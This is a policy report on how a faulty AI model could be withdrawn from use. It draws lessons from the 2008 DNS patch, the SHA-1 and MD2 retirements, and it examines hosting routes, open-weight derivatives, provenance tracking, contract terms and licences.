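The best example of simultaneous action came a year before the MD2 talk, and Kaminsky prompted that one too. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates a name such as amazon.com into the numerical address of a server. Early in 2008, Kaminsky found a practical way to make the servers that do this store a false address, which would send their users to a machine the attacker chose.

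When a DNS server queries another server for an address, it attaches a random number and accepts only an answer with the same number. There are 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker who sends forged answers needs 32,768 guesses on average, according to CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). An attacker who guessed wrong used to have to wait before trying again, but Kaminsky avoided the wait by querying one random name after another. The fix was to also vary the port from which the server sends its query. Faber estimated in *Responsible Disclosure* (2008) that this multiplied the possibilities by about 2^14, which makes roughly a billion combinations.

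The weakness was in the design of DNS, so nearly every vendor's product had it. Sixteen researchers met on 31 March 2008 (eWeek, *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole*) to agree on a solution. They met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, and the companies involved included Microsoft and Cisco. Kaminsky told MIT Technology Review that some people flew there without knowing what the flaw was (*The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*). O'Connor, who helped Microsoft host the meeting, expected difficulties because the release would involve open-source, proprietary and embedded software, each with its own way of reaching users (*DNS*, 2008).

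CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, then contacted about 150 vendors. It first sent a survey that gave no details, and later explained the flaw and the timetable. On 8 July more than 80 vendors joined the campaign to fix it, according to *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008). The official announcement, reproduced in Securosis' *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (2008), called this "the largest synchronized security update in the history of the Internet". CERT/CC's record dates some vendors' responses later, with FreeBSD's on 14 July and Apple's on 1 August.

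The vendors chose a single day because attackers often compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixes. If one vendor had released its fix early, it could have exposed the customers of all the others. This risk hardly existed with MD2, since even an attacker who fully understood the flaw couldn't do the computation needed to exploit it. The library developers could therefore release their fixes months apart without endangering one another's users.

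Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until a talk planned for 6 August, but two of them worked out and published the details on 21 July. Attack code was public two days later, and by 30 July CERT had confirmation of real attacks.

Many operators had not installed the fix by then. Among servers whose operators used Kaminsky's online test, the vulnerable share fell from 85 per cent on 8 and 9 July to just over 50 per cent on 25 July. Faber measured network traffic instead and found that 20 to 25 per cent of machines were still vulnerable after a month, when most of the patching had finished. Vendors had no way to make their customers install the fix, even though eighty of them could release it on the same day.

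Nobody could compel the DNS vendors either, and their fix, much like the MD2 change, caused little disruption. No customer had a legitimate need for predictable port numbers, and servers with the fix could still communicate with servers without it. Unlike in the MD2 case, the danger was immediate and shared, which gave the vendors a reason to organise.

### How browser makers retired SHA-1

SHA-1 had replaced both MD2 and MD5, but by 2005 it was showing weaknesses of its own. Retiring it was much harder because nearly everyone used it. McNeil (2014) circulated a news report headlined *98% of SSL enabled websites still using SHA-1 based weak Digital Certificates*.

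Advice alone achieved little. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for US government use in 2010, and in 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of browser makers and certificate authorities, recommended moving away from it. According to *Intent to Deprecate* (Sleevi, 2014), authorities didn't move because any that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would lose customers to one that still issued them.

Microsoft was the first to announce firm dates. In November 2013 it told certificate authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by the start of 2016, and said Windows would reject such certificates a year later. But it had left room to change the plan, and Sleevi thought the authorities were not taking it seriously. SHA-1 certificates that would outlast 2015 made up about 14 per cent of those Google had recorded since 2012, up from 9.6 per cent in an earlier count. About a dozen organisations had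 issued 92 per cent of them.

Google put pressure on the authorities' customers instead. In November 2014, Chrome 39 began showing a yellow triangle on the padlock of websites with SHA-1 certificates valid into 2017. Chrome 41 replaced the triangle with a red X in early 2015. The websites still worked, but visitors could see that something was wrong. Owners could usually fix this by requesting a new certificate, which was often free.

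Bruce Morton of Entrust, a certificate authority, argued that the warnings were unnecessary. SHA-1 was weak only against collisions, and a collision attack needs a new signature, so it would be enough for authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates and let the old ones expire. Sleevi replied that browsers cannot tell when certificates were really issued, because authorities sometimes backdate them. Morton was right about the type of attack, but his solution relied on every authority following the rules.

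Google also faced opposition for going first. One commenter on its announcement planned to advise people to switch to Firefox. Another ran a shop that got about a quarter of its visits from Windows XP, and older versions of XP could not read certificates signed with SHA-1's successors.

The use of SHA-1 fell. It accounted for more than half of encrypted traffic in 2015, according to Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error for sites using digital certificates* (2016). Certificate authorities mostly stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for the web in January 2016. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) put the share at 3.5 per cent in May 2016 and 0.8 per cent in October.

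The browser makers refused SHA-1 outright only after this. Whalley (2016), in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, scheduled the removal for Chrome 56 at the end of January 2017. Businesses could keep SHA-1 for their own internal certificates until 2019 if they changed a setting. An earlier Mozilla restriction, in January 2016, had cut off users behind equipment that intercepts web traffic, so Mozilla first tested for such equipment and then extended the ban gradually. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* records that 0.09 per cent of connections from Firefox 50 still involved SHA-1 certificates. The ban was due to reach all Firefox users on 24 February 2017, one day after researchers published the first practical SHA-1 collision (Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017)).

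Developers do not have to wait for an algorithm to fall out of use on its own, as MD2 had. The browser makers drove SHA-1 out of use in about two and a half years and then banned it with little disruption. They could do this because website owners needed browsers to reach their customers.

### Where MD2 survived

The library changes did not reach programs that had their own copy of the code. Android, Google's operating system for phones, included a copy of OpenSSL based on version 0.9.8h, so its developers had to delete the MD2 files themselves.

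Devices that never receive updates are a worse problem. A router with a library from 2008 will accept MD2 signatures for as long as it runs, and VeriSign's old root has still not expired. It is unclear how many such devices remained, but the DNS figures suggest there could have been many, since about a fifth of machines were still vulnerable after a month of publicity about an attack already in use.

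The Internet Engineering Task Force retired MD2 in March 2011, after the libraries had already acted. This was 19 months after Kaminsky's talk and about a year after OpenSSL 1.0.0. Turner and Chen's notice advised developers to "strongly consider removing support", but it was informational and bound nobody. They expected little disruption because the specifications that still mentioned MD2 mostly discouraged it or made it optional. Those specifications had probably done more to get rid of MD2 than the formal retirement did.

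OpenSSL still contained MD2 code, disabled by default, in November 2015, when Emilia Käsper proposed deleting it along with other obsolete algorithms. Käsper argued that code hardly anyone runs is a liability because developers must still keep it free of bugs. The developers of BoringSSL and LibreSSL, two offshoots of OpenSSL, had already deleted their MD2 code, and Google's several billion lines of code worked without it.

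Hubert Kario, an engineer at Red Hat, objected that MD2 still had a legitimate use. An archive might hold a document that someone signed with MD2 in the 1990s, and might have timestamped it every year since, using newer hash functions. The timestamps prove that the signature existed before anyone could forge it, so it is still good evidence, but checking it requires MD2. Kario wanted MD2 to stay available through a setting that users could change without recompiling the library. Käsper answered that people with old documents could use an older version of OpenSSL, which would have support until 2020, and asked for an example of a maintained program that needed MD2.

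The 2009 changes to certificate checks would not have affected Kario's archive, but deleting the MD2 code would have made the archive inaccessible. Projects could agree more easily to refuse MD2 where it was dangerous than to remove it altogether.

### Conditions to look for with an AI model

Low remaining use seems to matter most. MD5 had public evidence against it, a replacement, a tiny patch and a way back, and developers still waited for years because too many people depended on it. For an AI model, companies are likely to stop using it without compulsion if most of the following are true:

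- Deployers can check the evidence of the fault themselves, without relying on the provider's word.
- Little legitimate work still depends on the model, including work that outsiders cannot easily see.
- Most deployers already have a substitute that does the same job.
- Stopping the model takes a small change and leaves the rest of the product working.
- A deployer with a special need can keep the model for a time, but only by deliberately choosing to.
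- A few intermediaries can make the change for many deployers, so that a deployer who does nothing stops using the model.
- A deployer that stops early does not lose its customers to competitors that carry on.

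## How does one model reach many companies, and who can switch it off?

In 2009 the developers of a cryptographic library such as OpenSSL could publish a version that disabled MD2, but they could not install it on anyone's machine. The provider of a hosted AI model has more control than they did, because it can stop the model without the deployer's cooperation. The provider of an open-weight model has less, because each deployer runs its own copy of the trained parameters (weights) and nothing on the deployer's machines routinely checks for a newer version.

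Update control, the technical ability to change or stop what runs in a deployed product, therefore depends on how each company gets the model. Six routes are common, and a company may use more than one without realising it.

### Models that run on someone else's servers

The simplest route is the provider's own interface. The deployer's program sends a request naming a model, and the provider's servers return an answer. The weights never leave those servers. To withdraw the model, the provider stops serving that name, and the next request fails.

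This happened to developers who used Google's hosted copy of Gemma 3, one of its open-weight models. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemma 3 API not working*, one developer wrote that requests that had worked the day before now returned a "not found" error. Another had the same problem but could still use the newer Gemma 4. Both seem to have learned of the change from the error.

A provider can also restrict a hosted model without stopping it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists milder measures such as blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests and disabling some features. In one of its invented scenarios, a company lowers the request limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. Providers already cut off selected customers. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it ended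 access for firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Many companies instead reach models through a cloud platform they already use, such as Amazon Bedrock or its equivalents from Google and Microsoft. The cloud company usually runs its own copy of the weights. Amazon, for example, says Bedrock runs models in accounts that Amazon operates and the models' providers cannot enter. To withdraw a model, the provider then has to ask the cloud company to stop running it. Stopping it should take minutes once the cloud company agrees, but getting that agreement may take longer. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to "carefully address" cases in which a partner has the weights. If the weights are public, a cloud company may not need the provider's help to offer the model.

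A reseller or routing service offers many models through one interface. OpenRouter, a popular one, passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. The router typically doesn't hold the model's weights, but it can remove the model from its list. If that company shuts down its servers, a router may automatically send requests to another company that runs the same model, which is useful during an outage but would undermine a withdrawal.

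An intermediary can also cut off access to many models at once. Microsoft's GitHub Models let developers try 28 models through one service, and nocode.tech's *GitHub Models Dies July 30* warned that the service would stop at 15:59 UTC on 30 July 2026. Microsoft was closing a free service, not responding to a dangerous fault, but it could have used the same control to do so.

### Copies that the provider cannot reach

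Some customers do not want a supplier to be able to switch off their model. The US Department of Defense has run Claude on its classified networks, and in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use the model. In a court filing that April, Anthropic said it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday likewise says the company told the court it could not manipulate Claude on those networks.

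Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon was accusing it of getting inappropriately involved in how the military used its technology. If Anthropic's account of the classified copies is right, only the Pentagon could switch them off.

The Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude but expected to need months to do so. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported a six-month phase-out, although swapping models on a classified network takes minutes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, put the minimum at about three months. It cited a Defense One report that operators would have to change how they feed data to the model and check that a replacement worked as expected.

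The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files, most often on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A deployer downloads them and needs no further contact with the provider. Deleting the files stops new downloads from that page and may break programs that download the files during installation. Programs with a saved copy keep working. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because the restrictions they discuss would be "largely unenforceable".

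The provider can publish a corrected model, but deployers have to notice it, download it and change their products to use it. Ordinary software has package managers that automatically track versions and dependencies, which Hugging Face lacks, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026). Red Hat took 238 days after the MD2 embargo to ship its GnuTLS fix, but it had a way to deliver the fix to its customers.

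Developers can also turn the weights into a new model, called a derivative. They may fine-tune the original by training it further on their own examples, or add an adapter, a small trained component that leaves the original weights unchanged. They may quantize it, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, or merge its weights with those of other models. The derivative's maker can publish it under a new name or sell access to it. The original provider doesn't control the new files or the servers that run them. Someone would have to test whether the derivative still has the fault, because further training might have removed it.

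The table compares the six routes. The speeds are rough estimates of how quickly the model could stop once the person in control decides to act.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the model | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own interface | The provider | The provider | Minutes | No copy on this route |
| Cloud platform | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company, often at the provider's request | Minutes after it agrees | Copies on other platforms |
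| Reseller or routing service | The companies that run the model | Each of those companies; the router can remove it from its list | Minutes for each company | The model at any other company the router can use |
| Customer's or government's own environment | The customer or its contractor | The customer | Weeks or months if much work depends on it | The customer's copy until the customer removes it |
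| Downloadable weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Each deployer | Whenever the deployer learns of the fault and acts | Every saved copy |
| Fine-tuned or merged derivative | Its maker and anyone who has downloaded it | Whoever runs it | Often later, because its users may not know its origin | The derivative and any models made from it |

### What happened when Microsoft deleted released weights

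In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A commercial host, OctoAI, had already put it online for customers. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, so the people who kept copies had little reason to delete them.

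Microsoft had a stronger reason to withdraw VibeVoice, a model that turns text into realistic speech, which it released on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). An independent backup of the code, also titled *VibeVoice* (2025), dates the deletion of the large model's weights to 4 September, after they had been public for about nine days.

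Copies of the large model were still available afterwards. In *VibeVoice 7B*, LeeAeron offered a copy obtained from ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, and argued that Microsoft's licence allowed it. The owner of another *VibeVoice* page had duplicated a different user's copy. AEmotionStudio maintained a mirror, described in *VibeVoice*, so that its product, MAESTRO, could download the models, and restored the speech-generation code from a community version. People who installed MAESTRO could get the withdrawn model without searching for it.

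The deletion may still have reduced casual use. LeeAeron's copy had 64 downloads in a month and the duplicate had three. The quantized versions in cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF* had 1,890, though part of the description seems to fit a different Microsoft model. These numbers are small for Hugging Face, but they don't count people who had saved a copy earlier. The withdrawal was also incomplete, since a mirror of Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the large model "Disabled" but still links to the weights of a smaller one that does the same job.

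The same thing happened in 2026, when Microsoft's image model Mage-Flow disappeared from Hugging Face and someone uploaded an unmodified copy (*Mage-Flow*). The uploader did not say why the original was removed.

Google's removal of Gemma in 2025 was similar but much narrower. On 31 October, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented news stories about her, Google said it would take Gemma out of AI Studio, its website for developers. VentureBeat reported that the model remained available through Google's programming interface. The removal also left downloaded copies untouched. Blackburn (2025) replied that leaving AI Studio did not solve the problem because more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though that figure probably counts downloads rather than people.

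### How many derivatives are there?

Hugging Face listed 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) identified a parent for 750,495 of them, about 29 per cent. The rest include original models and derivatives whose makers recorded no parent, but the total does not show how many there are of each. Among derivatives with a recorded parent, the two most common kinds were adapters (270,177) and fine-tuned models (243,502).

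The largest connected group in the data contained 299,490 models. A fault in one model would not affect all of them, because a merged model can link two otherwise separate families. Most models had few or no descendants and a small number had very many, so the effect of withdrawing a faulty model would depend heavily on which model it was.

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models and found that Qwen's share of new ones rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Even a much less prominent model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 from one IBM model, some of them several generations removed.

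Estimates of the number of models derived from Qwen differ by a factor of two. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report that summer, quoted by Constellation Research. The two may have used different definitions. In *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Hugging Face had earlier counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base by mid-2025, but over 200,000 pages with a Qwen tag.

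Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so a complete list would be missing more than a thousand models within a week. Alibaba has released over 460 Qwen models. A fault in one of them would affect only part of the family, but someone would have to identify the affected models.

Download counts also don't show how many companies use a model. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download the weights once and run them on thousands of machines. Automated software tests can download a model repeatedly without anyone using it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues tried to remove such repeats in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) by counting only one download per user per day.

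They also found that many people get models from intermediaries that repackage other developers' work. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from lmstudio-community, a community account, accounted for the largest share of downloads, 16.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek, a major Chinese developer. Such accounts are a little like the Linux distributors of 2009, since a few of them serve many users. They could remove a faulty model from their pages, but unlike Red Hat, they have no routine way to update copies that people already have.

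### How would a deployer learn that it uses the model?

Suppose a provider announces a serious fault in version 2.1 of its model. A deployer that calls this version by name can search its code for that name. But providers often also offer a general name that always points to the latest version, and a deployer that uses the general name needs to know which version it pointed to at the time.

Intermediaries can change a model's name. OctoAI offered WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model Microsoft had built it from, and planned to switch that name to better variants as they appeared. A customer that searched its code for "WizardLM" after Microsoft withdrew the model would have found nothing. Companies that buy finished software have even less information, because their code may name only their own supplier, which in turn buys from the company that uses the model.

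Software companies already compile a "bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. An AI bill of materials would add the models, their origins and their licences, so a company could look up the affected model and find every product that uses it. But someone has to fill in the list correctly, and the public records it would draw on are often incomplete.

Ajibode and colleagues found that uploaders to Hugging Face left blank more than half of the fields for a model's licence and for how it was derived from another model. They trained software to infer the missing entries from a model's configuration file and tags. With these entries filled in, the number of chains of models in which they could trace how each model was made rose from 31,795 to 131,788. The software recovers how a developer made a derivative, such as by fine-tuning or quantization, but it does not identify a parent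 model that nobody recorded.

Written descriptions are not much more reliable. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested whether the parents of 2,055 derivatives, already known, could be identified from the text of their descriptions alone, because the data lacked the structured fields. A simple program that picked out every model name in the text found the right parent in 54.3 per cent of cases. Longpre and colleagues had to pay people to trace the origins of 2,875 popular models by hand, partly because Hugging Face's records often omitted those origins.

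Records of a model's origin get worse when people make copies from other copies. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* lists a community copy as its source, not Microsoft's original. Someone who checked only that entry against a list of models Microsoft had withdrawn would find no match.

One model can depend on another without sharing its weights, since developers often use one model to write or grade the training material for another. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) found 409 earlier models, datasets and other materials behind Olmo 3 Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, in chains up to eight steps long. The true number may be higher, because the search relied on public documents. An inventory could list all 409, but it is unclear whether a fault in a model that graded some training examples years ago should be a reason to withdraw Olmo.

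Signed model files let a deployer identify a model without relying on its name. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes, much as a certificate authority signs the hash of a certificate. A deployer can recompute the hashes to check that its files are the ones the publisher released. If the provider later publishes the hashes of a withdrawn model, the deployer can search for them and find an unmodified copy, such as the one of Mage-Flow, under any name. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists signatures or "fingerprints" for released models among its safeguards.

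However, a hash identifies only an exact copy. The user cstr converted VibeVoice into seven files ranging from 4.7 to 17.4 gigabytes, and none of them would have the same hash as Microsoft's originals. Fine-tuning and merging also change the hash. The signature, meanwhile, remains valid after the provider withdraws the model, just as VeriSign's 1996 signature remained valid after MD2 became unsafe. It proves only who published the file, so the deployer still needs to check a current list of withdrawn models. Users of a hosted model never receive the files and must rely on the host to tell them what it runs.

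### An example with 1,000 deployers

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 companies use one open-weight model, which its provider also offers as a hosted service. The provider finds a serious fault, switches off its own servers, deletes the public files and asks everyone else to stop using the model. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the routes combine, since nobody has measured the real shares.

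| Route | Deployers | Stop within an hour | Stop later, within a month | Stop after more than a month | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own interface | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud platform | 250 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Reseller or routing service | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Customer's own environment | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Downloaded weights | 200 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
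| Derivative | 100 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **450** | **300** | **130** | **120** |

In this example, 450 companies stop within an hour and 750 within a month, assuming that one cloud company acts at once and the others take longer. If all the cloud companies acted at once, 600 companies would stop within the hour, but 120 would still never stop. Of these, 110 run downloaded weights or a derivative, and many may not know that the provider has withdrawn the model. The other ten use a router that sends their requests to a host with its own copy.

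Suppose the provider had never released the weights, and the 300 companies in the last two rows had used the provider's own interface instead. All 300 would stop within an hour. The independent host could not have obtained a copy, so its ten customers would also lose access, say within a month. In total, 750 companies would stop within an hour and 960 within a month. The other 40, which have a copy in their own environment, would stop later.

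These totals don't account for how many people depend on each company, so one hospital group with a private copy could matter more than a hundred small firms that lose access in the first hour.

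## What can contracts and licences make those companies do?

Contracts usually let a provider stop serving a model, which is usually enough when the provider hosts it. They rarely require customers to stop using a model. Such a requirement would matter most for companies that hold their own copies, which made up most of the 120 that never stopped in the example above. Open-weight licences give the provider little power over those companies.

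### When may a provider switch off a hosted model?

The main providers seem to have written their suspension clauses with misbehaving customers in mind. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a customer who breaks its rules. It may also suspend service if the law forbids it, if providing it would become materially more expensive, if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off, or if there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". None of these clearly covers a model that runs normally but turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could argue that a badly faulty model is a risk to its services, but the phrase better describes hacking.

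OpenAI's wording comes closer. Its services agreement of May 2025 lets it suspend access to prevent a "Security Emergency", which includes a use of the service that could reasonably result in a "credible risk of harm". If a model gave dangerous medical advice, any hospital's use of it might qualify. But OpenAI also promises to restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, and a customer cannot fix a fault in OpenAI's model.

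Neither company needs a suspension clause to drop a single model, because customers buy access to a changing set of services. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer's remedy is to leave. The customer has five business days to decide and must then give 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same rule from the version dated 1 January 2026. Anthropic may end the whole agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. A provider that withdrew an unsafe model overnight would therefore probably, at worst, breach a notice requirement.

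### How much notice do customers get?

Providers routinely retire old models, mostly to free computing capacity for new ones, and publish how much notice customers will get. Anthropic lists its notice periods in *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI publishes a similar page. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company that runs Bedrock, sets notice periods for individual models in *Model lifecycle* and makes a more general promise in its customer agreement (AWS).

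| Company | Notice before an ordinary retirement | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None beside the promise; the suspension clause is separate |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | "Safety or compliance concerns" |
| AWS, for a model on Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's own exceptions |
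| AWS, for a material function of any service | At least 12 months | An emergency, a risk of harm to AWS or its services, intellectual property claims, or the law |

Google Cloud's standard terms have also promised 12 months' notice before Google discontinues a service without a similar replacement, with exceptions for legal requirements and material security risks.

These promises are fairly weak, since a company can edit its own web page. Another version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, and Claude 2 received exactly that in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety required a faster retirement, but OpenAI had removed that sentence by November. It also gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, from 14 October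 2026, and published no reason for the short period. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

OpenAI's is the only policy in the table that lists safety as a reason for withdrawing a model faster. AWS could presumably call a dangerous model an emergency, but its clause on "risk of harm to the Services or AWS" covers harm to Amazon and its systems, not to the public.

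The retirement schedule for the same model also differs between platforms. Apart from GPT-6.1 Sol, models on Bedrock follow the dates that AWS publishes, whatever their providers have announced. Google likewise sets its own dates for the copies of Claude that it manages. Anthropic could retire a Claude model on its own servers after 60 days while Bedrock's customers kept using it for months. This is harmless if the model is just old, but if it is unsafe, Anthropic needs an agreement with each cloud company to withdraw it faster. Some smaller platforms already allow for this. DigitalOcean, for example, says it may adjust its notice periods to match those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

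### Who pays for the interruption?

The deployer bears most of the losses when a provider suspends a model. Anthropic accepts no liability for customers' losses from a suspension. For other claims, Anthropic and OpenAI both cap what they owe at roughly the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both exclude lost profits. OpenAI makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and accepts no liability for failures that result from government action.

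Suppose a software company pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $400,000 in sales when the provider withdraws it for a month. The company could recover at most $60,000, and it might recover nothing because its loss consists of sales. It may also owe refunds to its own customers, whose contracts promised a working product.

This division of costs makes it easier for a provider to withdraw a model early, on incomplete evidence. But it gives the deployer a reason to keep using the model until the provider acts. A deployer that stops by choice can't tell its customers that it had no choice, and they may accuse it of breaking the contract. The developers who disabled MD2 did not have this worry, because they gave their libraries away and disclaimed liability.

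### Where the duty to stop gets lost

A contract creates duties only for the people who agree to it. The English case *Dunlop v Selfridge* (1915) shows how this can stop a manufacturer from enforcing its terms against a company that buys through a dealer. Dunlop sold tyres to a dealer, Dew, on condition that Dew made its trade customers keep to Dunlop's list prices. Selfridge, a department store, bought tyres from Dew and promised Dew that it would keep to those prices, then sold below them. Dunlop sued Selfridge and lost, because Selfridge had made its promise to Dew rather than to Dunlop.

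A model provider is often in Dunlop's position. For example, a hospital might buy note-taking software that calls a model on a cloud platform. The hospital has a contract with the software company, which has one with the cloud company, which has one with the provider. If the provider finds a serious fault and wants the hospital to stop using the model, it has no contract with the hospital to enforce.

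The provider's contract with the cloud company first needs to include a right to demand a fast shutdown. These contracts are generally private, so it is hard to know how many include this right. If the cloud company agrees to a shutdown, the model stops for everyone on that platform, whether or not the hospital consents. If the cloud company delays, the provider has to persuade the software company.

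The provider may well have a contract with the software company too. AWS warns in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* that customers may have to accept a seller's own licence. AI21 Labs, for instance, sells its models there directly, under its own terms. Anthropic (2024) used a direct agreement for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud, and it uses one for US government buyers who order from the reseller Carahsoft (Anthropic). These agreements bypass the intermediary, but they bind only the company that accepted them, and the hospital has accepted nothing from the provider.

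Providers do ask their customers to pass some duties on to users. Anthropic's customers must tell their users to check factual claims in the model's answers, and those users may use the service only within Anthropic's policies. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer must ensure that its users follow OpenAI's technical documentation. OpenAI can also ask a customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules, and can suspend the user itself if the customer doesn't. These duties concern how people use a model that OpenAI or Anthropic is willing to supply, so a customer could obey all of them without telling a hospital that the model behind its software was unsafe.

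OpenAI has written a clause very close to the missing one, but it covers intellectual property disputes. If OpenAI believes its service is likely to draw an infringement claim, the customer must promptly follow reasonable instructions, including any to "replace, modify, or cease use of the Service". A few more words would extend that duty to serious safety faults. The software company would still need a matching clause in its contract with the hospital, and anyone further along the chain would need one too.

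Ordinary model retirements show how the last step works today. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers who build automated workflows that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date, and asked them to choose a replacement. The notice needed no legal force because Anthropic's servers would reject the requests anyway. If Make's customers had been running their own copies of the models, they could have ignored the notice and kept using them.

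The provider of a hosted model also knows which accounts are using it. Anthropic emails those customers before it retires a model and lets them export a record of which models each access key has called. But it advises customers of cloud platforms to look up the dates themselves "instead of relying on an email". OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that programs can check. When it retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned on its servers.

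### What open-weight licences allow

A licence can reach more people than a contract. It permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so the owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, even if they never agreed to anything. However, it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a human author. If it doesn't, a licence works only as a contract, and someone who gets the files from a third party may have no obligations to the provider.

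The most permissive licences don't give the owner a power to withdraw a model. The MIT licence, for example, grants permission to use, copy and modify the work and has no clause about ending that permission. Lawyers disagree about whether an owner could revoke it, but a company that had built a product relying on it would have a good argument that the owner could not. Microsoft released VibeVoice under this licence, so people who re-uploaded the model after its deletion could argue that they had the right to.

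Under Apache 2.0, a provider cannot revoke a user's copyright licence, because the grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". A user can lose the separate patent licence by suing over patents, but not because the software turns out to be unsafe. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models, the family with the most derivatives, under Apache 2.0, so it cannot revoke the licences for those models on safety grounds.

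If a user breaches Meta's licence for its Llama models, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. But if researchers found a serious fault in a Llama model, Meta could not use this clause against a bank that had followed every rule. Google's terms for Gemma 3 are similar, and also give Google the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it believes that a user has broken them.

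The OpenRAIL licences come closest to imposing a duty to accept a safety update. They give free access to a model but forbid certain uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The version that accompanied the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 also required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". A provider could therefore publish a corrected model and point to this clause, but the clause would not help a provider that had no corrected model to offer. Many people openly kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after version 2.0 came out, because they preferred the older version's pictures.

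Under that licence, the provider also reserves the right to restrict use remotely if a user breaks the terms. But the files contain no mechanism for doing so, and the provider has no list of who downloaded them.

A developer that terminates a licence must still enforce the termination. If a small firm ran a quantized copy of a Llama model under another name for a purpose that Meta forbids, Meta would have to discover the firm, show that its model came from Llama, and perhaps sue in the firm's own country. It could do this to one large company, but hardly to thousands of small ones. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, recommends licences that prohibit harmful uses, but acknowledges that after an open release the developers "will in effect be unable to decommission AI systems" that others build on the weights. OpenAI has the same difficulty with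 the software that some customers install on their own machines. It can end that licence by written notice, and the customer must then delete every copy, but OpenAI relies on the customer to do it.

In 2009 the library projects had even less legal power. OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS each had a different open-source licence, and none required users to install a new version or stop accepting MD2 signatures. The change that disabled MD2 spread through distributors' routine updates instead.

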